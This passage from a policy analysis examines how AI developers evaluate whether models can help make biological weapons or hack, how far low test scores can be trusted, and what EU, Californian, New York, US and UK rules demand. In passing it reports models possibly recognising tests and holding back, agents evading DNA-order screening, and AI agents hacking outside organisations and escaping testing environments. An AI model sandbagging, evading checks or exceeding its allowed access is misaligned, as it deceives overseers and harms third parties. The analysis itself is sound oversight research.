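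Automated tests gave that argument little support. Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent on SecureBio's virology test, against an expert average of 22 per cent, and passed Anthropic's threshold of 0.80 on both long virology tasks. In a newer test from the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, a model studies a small set of RNA sequences with measured properties, predicts the properties of others and designs better ones. Mythos Preview's average results beat those of at least three-quarters of the 57 skilled people who had taken the test. Anthropic describes the test as a "necessary but insufficient" indicator of the ability to design novel sequences, so a poor result would have suggested that the model lacked this ability.

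Anthropic also retired several tests. Some were already saturated, and it dropped a set of short computational biology tasks because of new concerns about how it had specified and scored them. It said the retired tests had played only a very limited role in past decisions. But a year earlier, poor performance on computational biology tasks was one of its reasons for ruling out the higher threshold for Opus 4, and a capable model can fail a task that is badly specified.

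The main evidence came from more than a dozen experts in fields such as virology and biosecurity, who tried to get the model to help design, make and use a weapon, then rated its help from 0 to 4. A 2 meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time, a 3 that it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 that it offered rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Anthropic would have taken ratings of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, as a meaningful sign of the higher capability. The median rating was 2. Two biology experts gave a 3 and nobody gave a 4.

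That is well below the threshold. If a third of all such experts would rate the model a 4, there would be a less than 1 per cent chance that none of twelve did. The result is also more reassuring because the known errors in expert opinion tend to exaggerate danger. The experts who forecast Active Site's laboratory trial expected far too much from AI, and one of Anthropic's red-teamers suspected that a model seems most helpful outside a person's own field partly because the person doesn't notice its mistakes. Elicitation is a more serious concern, because a virologist may not know how to get the best results from a language model.

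Anthropic also ran an uplift trial relevant to the lower threshold, using a known virus. Biologists with PhDs but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering the virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if people using the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures.

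| Who wrote the protocols | Number of protocols | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5, in an earlier trial | 10 | 5.6 |

People with Mythos Preview did significantly better than the six who had only the internet, but even the best protocol contained two critical failures. The model did about as well alone as with a biologist, so the biologists may have added little. The group with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than the earlier group with Opus 4.5. Anthropic notes that differences between the trials may explain part of such gaps, since the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. A difference of one failure between models in separate trials is therefore weak evidence that one model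 helps more than the other.

The mark of 1.8 is easier to interpret than most pass marks because any one failure ruins the procedure. If all 18 failures were equally likely and independent, about 0.7 per cent of protocols would have no failures when the average is 4.3, and about 15 per cent when it is 1.8. Real errors are neither equally likely nor independent, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a model could go from producing almost no sound protocols to producing a fair number over a fairly short stretch of the scale. Anthropic emphasises that even a perfect protocol would leave a significant gap between writing and execution, because the laboratory work is difficult even for experts.

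In a second trial, ten biologists used the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Anthropic would have considered it notable if even one plan was credible and substantially better because of the model, and if the results were distinguishable from those of earlier models. Outside graders found no such plan, and several noticed that the model had elaborated on unworkable ideas without questioning them. The experts in the red-teaming exercise, by contrast, could usually reach a largely feasible scenario with the model's help. Anthropic concluded that the model makes experts more capable but can't replace their expertise.

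### A closer decision for Mythos 5

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 also fell short of the novel-weapons threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". By then it had redefined the threshold so that a model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 probably can't replace such a specialist for most kinds of expertise, but could speed up a well-resourced expert team's work on a novel biological weapon and materially improve the team's chances of success.

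The April wording, read literally, would probably cover that kind of help. Anthropic had said in April that it didn't intend such a literal reading, because many models already make experts more productive, and that it would probably revise the text. It therefore made the change openly, and the new definition is clearer. The change still shows that whether a developer can say a model lacks a capability depends on how it defines the capability as well as on the tests. A model can lack the capability as defined and still add to the risk. Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model.

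The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold came from a harmless counterpart to weapons work, much as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, spent 16 hours designing a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three were specialists in plant disease, including two of the world's leading experts on the problem, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

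Anthropic suggests that access to Mythos 5 cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The exercise is consistent with that but can't establish it. Generalists would take the top two places one time in five if specialist knowledge made no difference, and they could still do so, less often, if specialists had a modest advantage. Every team had the model, so nobody knows how the same people would have ranked without it.

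Other results were mixed. Expert red-teamers called Mythos 5 the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said it did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist. Seven chemists with the model did significantly better than three with only the internet. In the biological scenario trial, five teams of three reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. These five failures are weak evidence that such teams can't produce a sound plan, because even if 45 per cent of them could, all five would fail about one time in twenty.

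Anthropic based its final decision mainly on two weaknesses that reviewers saw across these exercises. The model recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced anything they considered new. It also had poor strategic judgement, carrying out plans despite detecting flaws in them and overlooking how errors build up over a long project. Anthropic sensibly gave less weight to faults that it expects better prompting and software could fix, such as invented citations.

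Anthropic acknowledges that it could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory before release, so it doesn't know whether they would work. It also argues that models usually do worse in real use than on well-defined tests, so it gives impressive scores less weight. Active Site's trial supports this argument for novices. But Anthropic says it knows this gap best from software engineering. The threshold also concerns expert teams, and there are no published laboratory trials with such teams.

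Anthropic gave low scores even less weight than high ones. On one of the long virology tasks, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, just below the 0.80 mark that Mythos Preview had passed. Anthropic read the answers and found that they were shorter and often skipped small steps that earned credit under the rubric. It concluded that Mythos 5 was not less capable than Mythos Preview in any way that mattered. Anthropic could disregard the low score because, for known weapons, it now presumes that a model as strong as Mythos 5 has the capability unless it has compelling evidence against it.

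For novel weapons, Anthropic used both corroboration and a safety margin. It judged Mythos 5 to be near the threshold, without presuming that the model had crossed it, and added filters that restrict advanced biology research in the public version, Claude Fable 5. Vetted researchers can apply for access to the full capabilities. These measures protect less against theft, and Anthropic thinks that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting the model without its safeguards.

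### The outside review of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic reached the same conclusion for the next model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence agreed that the model probably fell short of the novel-weapons threshold, but they worried that the decision depended too heavily on slow, subjective assessments by a few people. Some of the human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three experts rated the model's help with chemical weapons.

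The reviewers also suspected that the RNA design test, one of the few automated tests, understated the model's ability. People taking the test have two to three hours, while the model had two hours of computing and an allowance of a million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The reviewers estimated that people had two to ten times the model's resources. They asked Anthropic to raise the allowance or show how the score changed with it. More computing might make little difference, but Anthropic could check this easily, while most doubts about these tests are harder to settle.

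Human tests may become harder to rely on as models improve faster and developers have less time before release. The reviewers therefore wanted new automated tests aimed at the real bottlenecks in making a weapon, and noted that Anthropic had introduced none for the higher threshold since May. These would be faster, but nobody would have compared them with a realistic outcome either. The reviewers also asked for outsiders to examine the unpublished evidence, which would address the problem of subjective judgement more directly. Anthropic had given outside testers a near-final version of the model to examine other risks, such as its ability to act on its own, but disclosed no such assessment for chemical and biological weapons.

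### OpenAI and GPT-6.2

OpenAI's wording has become firmer. In 2025 it only presumed that ChatGPT agent was High in biology. In July 2026 it was still "treating" all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology, including the smallest and cheapest (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). By November it had determined that both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, "meet" the High threshold, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). If the change in wording is deliberate, OpenAI has moved from presuming the capability to accepting that the models have it.

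In hacking, the same change took only weeks. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached Critical, the level above High. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Developers can resolve such doubts faster in hacking than in biology because they can watch a model find and exploit a real flaw. OpenAI released the model to the public with stronger protections, even though it had confirmed a capability at the highest level.

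For biology, OpenAI places GPT-6.2 at High, which implies that it falls short of Critical. The headings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sort the biology tests into those used to assess High capability, those used to assess Critical capability, and "additional informational assessments". This helps readers see which results OpenAI relies on for each decision. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, reproduces OpenAI's descriptions of three tests that the company calls exploratory:

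- Bio-Probe tests whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics.
- EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can develop new methods for prediction problems in computational biology, and grades accuracy and novelty separately.
- A test by Sequitur Research measures how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can carry out alone. The project involves changing the DNA of three harmless organisms.

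Bio-Probe is closer to reality than a quiz because its answers come from real experiments that the model can't have read about. But it has only 21 results. If each result gave one yes-or-no question and a model got 16 right, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 55 to 89 per cent. The Sequitur test covers the planning and recovery from mistakes that quizzes leave out, but only in simulation, and OpenAI hasn't yet set a threshold for concern. OpenAI links EUREKA-Bench to harm by suggesting that open-ended scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research that is hard to anticipate, which is plausible but is an argument from face validity.

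OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a version of Astra without safeguards would reveal dangerous ideas in response to short, open-ended prompts like those a non-specialist might write. They found that the model struggled to combine known concepts into new threats, much the same weakness that Anthropic's reviewers saw in Mythos 5. This agreement is somewhat reassuring because different experts tested different models. But short prompts show what a beginner might get from a model, and a skilled team working with it for weeks might get much more. Mowshowitz doubts that the GPT-6.2 models deserve a Critical rating in biology but is not confident, partly because the models may recognise tests and hold back.

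SecureBio independently tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release. The model scored about 61 per cent on the virology test and about the same on a new version that is harder to pass by using shortcuts (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). It did slightly better than the earlier GPT-6 Astra on some biology tests and worse on others, so SecureBio saw no distinct step change. This comparison supports a claim that the new model is not much more dangerous than the earlier one, but it does not show how dangerous either model is.

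SecureBio's most useful finding concerned safeguards, and came from a test in which agents try to evade the checks that DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous orders. With OpenAI's external filters switched off, an early version of Astra refused only 2 per cent of these requests, while earlier models had refused them all. SecureBio reported this four days after receiving access, and OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. When a developer assumes a model has the capability, outside testers can look for faults like this one that the developer can fix before release. The developer would find it much harder to act on a finding about capability in the same few weeks.

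OpenAI tests its specialised biology models with many of the same proxies. The headings of its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) include an open-ended form of ProtocolQA and a virology troubleshooting test, both of which the company was already using in 2025. They also include a test of whether a model can predict which altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble properly. Anthropic used a test of the same name for Mythos 5. If the two companies rely on the same proxies, agreement between their results is weaker evidence than it would be if their tests were different.

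### The developers compared

Google DeepMind and xAI also presumed or acknowledged some biological capability in their August 2025 cards. The table lists those older decisions alongside the 2026 ones.

| Model | Capability and verdict | Evidence for the verdict | Stated link to real harm | Treatment of doubt | Closest view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, known weapons | Presumed present | High scores, red-teaming, strength of earlier models | Can save even experts substantial time | Safeguards without a firm finding | Presumption |
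| Claude Mythos 5, novel weapons | Said to be absent, near the border | Experts saw little originality and poor judgement | Must replace scarce experts; designs untested in a laboratory | Extra filters and restricted access | Corroboration, with a margin |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biology | High, below Critical | Tests for each level; two experts saw weak threat ideas | Some tests called useful proxies | Some tests labelled exploratory | Presumption at High, corroboration at Critical |
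| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, biology | Early alert reached, main threshold undecided | Knowledge of some weapons scenarios | Tested knowledge necessary but not sufficient | Safeguards during further study | Margin and presumption |
| Grok 4, biology | No claim of inability | Virology scores far above experts | High scores need not mean more risk | Filters added | None; acted on a high score |

None of these decisions rests solely on a low score from an automated biology test, partly because leading models now rarely score low on such tests. The cards therefore don't show how the companies would treat a low score. Outside biology, xAI cleared Grok 4 of radiological and nuclear danger without any test.

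Meta comes closest to the permissive view in its use of the low hacking scores of its open coding model, although it admits more directly than most developers that the tests are partial proxies. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba had published nothing about biology tests by June 2025. Readers can't place a developer under any of the five views if it publishes neither tests nor reasons.

### What a reporting standard asks

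A common standard would make such comparisons easier. *STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, based partly on advice from 23 experts in government, research, civil society and AI companies. Reviewers can give a report one point, half a point or no points for each criterion. The standard does not fully cover red-teaming or uplift trials, although Anthropic's argument about novel weapons now relies mostly on them.

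Three criteria concern a test's link to harm. First, the developer must name the capability the test measures and describe the threat, including the type of attacker and how they would misuse the model. For full credit, it must also briefly explain why the test is a suitable measure and mention any major limitations, such as differences between the measured skill and the real one. Second, it must state whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability. Full credit requires specific score ranges, a reason for them, and a statement of whether the developer set them before running the test. Third, it must give an example question and answer, with sensitive details removed if necessary.

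The second criterion would have addressed much of Stein-Perlman's 2025 complaint that developers did not explain which scores would worry them. Anthropic's thresholds for "notable" performance on its biology tests partly address it. They identify which results would be a sign of danger, but not which results, if any, would show that a model lacks the capability. For instance, a virology score above the expert average is notable, but a score just below it is little evidence either way.

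The standard requires less when a test is not a significant part of the safety assessment and the developer says so. OpenAI's "exploratory" label is therefore good practice, and developers could reasonably use it for many unvalidated tests. The label would be misleading only if a developer called a test exploratory when the score was high and relied on it when the score was low. Deciding the test's role in advance would prevent that.

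*STREAM (ChemBio)* covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer can meet it in full with a badly flawed test. In one of its model answers, for example, an imaginary developer justifies a troubleshooting benchmark by reporting that its expert consultants often describe troubleshooting as a necessary step. The developer then treats any score below 60 per cent, the level of an undergraduate, as strong evidence against the dangerous capability, because multiple-choice questions are probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. The developer explains this permissive view clearly but has not compared the test with any laboratory result. Readers would at least know that the claim depended on expert opinion about a necessary step, and could decide how far to trust it. A further criterion could require developers to state whether anyone has compared the benchmark's scores with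 a realistic outcome, and what they found, which they could do in one sentence for most current tests.

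## What laws, codes and standards ask of these tests

None of the laws, codes and guidelines compared here requires a developer to check a capability test against a realistic outcome before relying on a low score. The European Union comes closest, because companies that sign its code of practice must give reasons for trusting their tests. California and New York mainly require large developers to publish their methods and follow them. American and British government bodies also publish advice and test models, but they are not regulators.

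### What the EU means by external validity

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out one way to meet these duties. The European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code isn't conclusive evidence that a company complies with the Act. But according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026), the Code also affects companies that haven't signed, because it informs how the Commission views their alternative methods.

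Appendix 3.1 requires signatories to conduct their main evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour", which includes external validity. The glossary defines this as ensuring that results are "suitably calibrated" to serve as a proxy for how the model behaves outside the test. Calibrating a thermometer means comparing its reading with a known temperature, such as that of melting ice. If calibrating an AI test meant making a similar comparison, a test whose results had never been checked against behaviour outside the test would not meet the requirement.

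The glossary then makes the requirement much easier to meet. A company may show external validity by, for example, documenting the test environment, how varied it is and how it differs from the real world. None of this requires checking the test's results against real outcomes. Meta could probably meet the requirement for its hacking tests by repeating what it already reports, that they include no realistic corporate network and no defenders. The regulator would learn that the tests differ from a real attack, but not how much the difference changes the results.

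The Code is more specific about internal validity, meaning that a result is accurate within the test setting. Its glossary gives eleven examples of how to show this, including large enough samples, repeated runs and keeping test questions out of the training data. A company could follow all of this advice and still not know how its very precise score relates to harm.

The definition of external validity also covers only the model's behaviour. A virology test would meet it if the model answered users' questions as well as it answered the test questions, even though novices using the model might still fail in the laboratory, as most did in Active Site's trial. Companies must address that gap separately, by modelling how the risk could lead to harm and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be, though the estimate can be as simple as rating the risk "moderate".

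The European AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, could try to demand more. The glossary's methods are only examples, and Samwald and colleagues note that the right way to show external validity will vary by risk. Signatories must also use evaluations that are at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond accepted best practice. The Office could argue that a written description is no longer enough for a biology test, now that researchers have run laboratory trials. A company could reply that the Code lists human uplift studies alongside question sets and benchmarks and makes none of them compulsory, and on the wording alone this is the better argument.

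The requirements on elicitation are stricter. Signatories must at least match the skill of the relevant attackers in drawing out a model's abilities, minimise the risk of sandbagging, and give evaluators enough time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Two outside groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released after the Code came out. These requirements make it more likely that a low score reflects the model's true ability on the test, but they don't make the test any more relevant to the harm.

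### Where doubt about a test goes

A company that can't show that its test tracks harm can still use the test, but it must allow for the doubt. Measure 4.1 requires the company to define tiers of risk based on what a model can do, then apply them with a safety margin that reflects uncertainties in its assessment. One example the Code gives is the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". An unvalidated proxy has no such history, so a company that took this seriously would need a wide margin. But the Code requires only an "appropriate" margin, and what is appropriate is hard to judge without knowing how harm changes with the score.

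The same measure makes it hard for a company to avoid inability arguments altogether. For weapons, hacking, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, the company must define at least one tier that its model has not reached. It may presume that its model can help a novice with a known weapon, but it must still be able to say that the model has not reached a more dangerous tier.

Measure 7.2 then requires the company to give the AI Office a Model Report. In it, the company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe its safety margins and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. For an inability argument, those are the conditions that would make its premises false. A company relying on a model's poor score in protocol troubleshooting might write that its argument would fail if newer tools raised the score, or if users could easily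 get troubleshooting help elsewhere.

The company must update the report if one of those conditions comes about, or if developments "materially undermine the external validity" of its evaluations. Suppose researchers ran the missing trial with a low-scoring model and found that it greatly helped novices in the laboratory. A signatory still relying on that test to justify a model would have to revisit its reasoning. This is an advantage over a one-off approval because a company can't ignore later evidence against its test, but nobody is required to look for that evidence.

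Companies must also report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Reporting only the tests with reassuring scores would not comply with the Code. Outsiders will find this harder to check than the AI Office, which gets the report without redactions except where national security law requires them. The public gets a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

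Under Measure 4.2, a company may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and then assess the risks again. Because the company makes this determination itself, reliance on an unvalidated test blocks a release only if the company or the AI Office decides that the justification is too weak.

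Two of the Code's recitals, the introductory statements that guide its interpretation, sound more demanding. One allows methods less advanced than the state of the art if they can "conclusively" rule out a risk, which a low score on an unvalidated proxy could hardly ever do. The other recognises the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment, as they are for most tests of dangerous capabilities. But it concludes only that companies should take account of trends in research and adoption when they identify risks, not that they should presume a model has a capability they can't rule out.

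### When low scores replace outside evaluation

Signatories must normally have qualified outsiders evaluate a model as well as testing it themselves. They can skip the outside evaluation if they search early for evaluators and find none, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty. They can also skip it if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, and low benchmark scores count directly towards showing this.

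A reference model must have gone on the market before the Code's publication, or have completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The company must know its design and abilities well, and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Under Appendix 2.2, the new model must then meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- The company foresees no materially different route to harm.
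- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on every relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from negligible error and minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk has risen.

The company must also leave a "sufficiently wide" safety margin for measurement errors and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

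These conditions give unvalidated proxies less weight than they first appear to. A comparison requires knowing only that a model with equal or lower scores is no more dangerous than the reference, not how dangerous a score of 40 per cent is. Requiring equal or lower scores on every relevant benchmark is stricter than comparing averages. The other conditions cover some cases that scores would miss. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 before the Code came out, so the model could serve as a reference even though Anthropic had not ruled out that it could help with known weapons. A new model with the same scores but much weaker filters would fail the comparison, because the company would know that the new model's safeguards were worse.

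The comparison still relies on the benchmarks to reveal differences the company doesn't know about. For instance, training on laboratory records might make a model much better at guiding laboratory work without raising its quiz scores. A company that didn't notice this could meet every condition in good faith. An outside evaluator might have found the improvement, but the exemption means the company doesn't have to appoint one.

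In an invented example, a new model has a 10 per cent chance of being materially more dangerous than its reference model. The benchmark has an even chance of tracking the harm and the same error rates as in the earlier calculations. A result no higher than the reference model's then reduces the chance that the new model is more dangerous to about 4 per cent. If an equally reliable outside evaluation with separate flaws also found nothing, the chance would fall to about 1.6 per cent. If the benchmark certainly tracked the harm, its result alone would reduce the chance to about 0.6 per cent. Outside evaluation is therefore most useful when the benchmark is doubtful, but the exemption doesn't depend on whether anyone has validated the benchmark.

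Small increases in risk could also add up to a material increase if a company compared each new model only with its predecessor, which is why Anthropic was wary of doing so with Opus 4. The Code lets a company disregard a minor rise in capability and doesn't expressly require it to compare every later model with the same original reference. The AI Office could address this by asking companies to keep the reference fixed.

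A company's new leading model usually beats its predecessor on something, so the exemption will mostly help smaller or cheaper models, for which inability arguments are most plausible anyway. For similarly safe models, signatories may also skip some later updates and publications, and they need not give outside researchers free access after release. A sensible compromise would keep the exemption but require that someone has validated at least one of the benchmarks.

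### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, 2026). The Commission can also restrict access to a model and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

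The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) reports that companies whose models pose systemic risks received extra questions about their duties to evaluate models and reduce those risks.

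In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the requests as an investigation. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the EU AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily submitted documents insufficient. It quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, as saying that the requests concerned security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission later asked both companies how they had changed their risk assessment.

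Reports up to late November describe requests for information but no findings or fines. They mention no decision on whether documenting a test's limits is enough to show external validity.

The break-ins provide some of the evidence that hacking tests usually lack, because an agent that gets into a real company's systems has shown what it can do outside a practice network. Under the Code, serious incidents and near misses are grounds for updating a Model Report, so a signatory might have to reconsider a conclusion it had based on lower scores. But Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that legal experts are questioning how far the EU's powers extend when models escape from testing environments.

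Martino Lena argues that companies don't have to disclose, as separate decisions, what they count as a conclusive evaluation or when they stop testing. This is somewhat overstated for companies that have signed the Code, because they must justify accepting a risk and keep track of the key decisions in their assessment. But the Code doesn't require them to present those choices in a common format so that the Office can compare them. GovAI identifies the same problem in biology, where methods, baselines and reporting formats differ between companies. It recommends that companies report biological uplift in a standardised format and link each capability threshold to a named response.

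A standard format would help the Office see which companies had measured uplift at all, but the Office would still need to check what they reported. Uuk summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups warn that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results. The European Commission has taken some steps towards this. It has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators (*Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*) and sought expert advice on "embedded evaluations" (*Call for participants*).

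### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law addresses catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert-level help with a weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people in one incident.

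A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities. With each new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The developer does not have to show that its test results correspond to real harm. It could use an unvalidated test to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, as long as it described this approach and followed it.

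The law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may be a stronger constraint. Suppose a developer announces that its model can't help anyone make a weapon, based only on a low score on a test that it knows nobody has validated. California's attorney general might argue that the statement is misleading and seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But the law exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, and the developer could point to experts who consider such scores informative. A developer that reported only the score and its limits would face a much lower risk of a penalty. The ban therefore encourages modest claims but gives developers little reason to validate their tests.

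The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) that legislators passed in June 2025 might have gone further. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Repeating a test shows whether the score is right, but it doesn't show whether the score has anything to do with harm. The ban on release, however, would have given a court a reason to ask what the score meant.

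Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed on changes that brought it closer to California's law. It relies on published safety frameworks and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so it has not yet been enforced. As in California, a developer that can't connect its tests to real harm faces no penalty for that alone.

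### Advice and testing by the American and British governments

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance. In January 2025 it issued a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which advises developers to measure and manage the risk of misuse before they release a model. Its January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks covers how to choose a benchmark for a stated purpose, run it and report the results. Stating the purpose lets readers ask whether the benchmark suits it. But developers can follow voluntary guidance selectively, and NIST doesn't penalize those who can't show that a test tracks harm.

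NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for capabilities that could threaten national security. Its 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek compared them with leading American models on benchmarks that included hacking challenges. Like the comparison in Appendix 2.2 of the EU Code, this can show which model scores higher even if no one knows how much harm either could do. CAISI had less need to know this because it was not deciding whether to approve the models.

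Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been unusually explicit about the limits of its tests. When the government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, it said the institute's evaluations would not aim to declare any system safe, because existing techniques might not justify doing so. AISI has since done more than most organisations to connect written tests with practical results, including having some AI-written protocols tried in a laboratory. It also combines automated tests with red-teaming and studies of people using models. But it is not a regulator and can't require developers to do the same.

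### How each regime treats an unvalidated low score

| Regime | Legal force | Must a developer show that a test tracks harm? | If it can't | Closest view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, main rules | Voluntary route to meeting a binding law | Partly; describing how the test differs from reality may be enough | Allow for the doubt in the margin; don't proceed if the risk is unacceptable | Safety margin, with corroboration |
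| EU Code, similarly safe models | Same | No; scores must be no higher than a reference model's | No effect if the model meets the other conditions | Accepting the low score, with a margin |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | No | No direct penalty, but misleading claims can bring one | Developer's choice |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | No | No direct penalty | Developer's choice |
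| NIST and CAISI | Voluntary guidance and testing | No | No penalty | Developer's choice |
| UK AISI | No regulatory powers | No, though AISI checks some of its own tests | No penalty | Corroboration |

The EU Code is the hardest to classify because it combines parts of several views. Its main rules let a company count a low score as evidence, but require a margin for doubt and normally an outside evaluation. An outside evaluation is weaker corroboration than a human trial because the evaluators may use the same kinds of benchmark as the company. For similarly safe models, the Code does not require an outside evaluation and comes much closer to accepting the low score on its own, although the company must still leave a margin and look for other signs of danger.

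None of these regimes requires developers to presume a capability they can't rule out, or to give a low score no weight. The precautionary recital in the EU Code points towards that presumption but doesn't require it. AISI's refusal to declare models safe resembles the strictest view, but it applies to AISI's own verdicts and doesn't stop a developer from citing a low score. SB 53 is compatible with all five views, because a developer can comply whether it accepts every low score or ignores them all, as long as it publishes its approach, follows it and doesn't mislead anyone about the risk.
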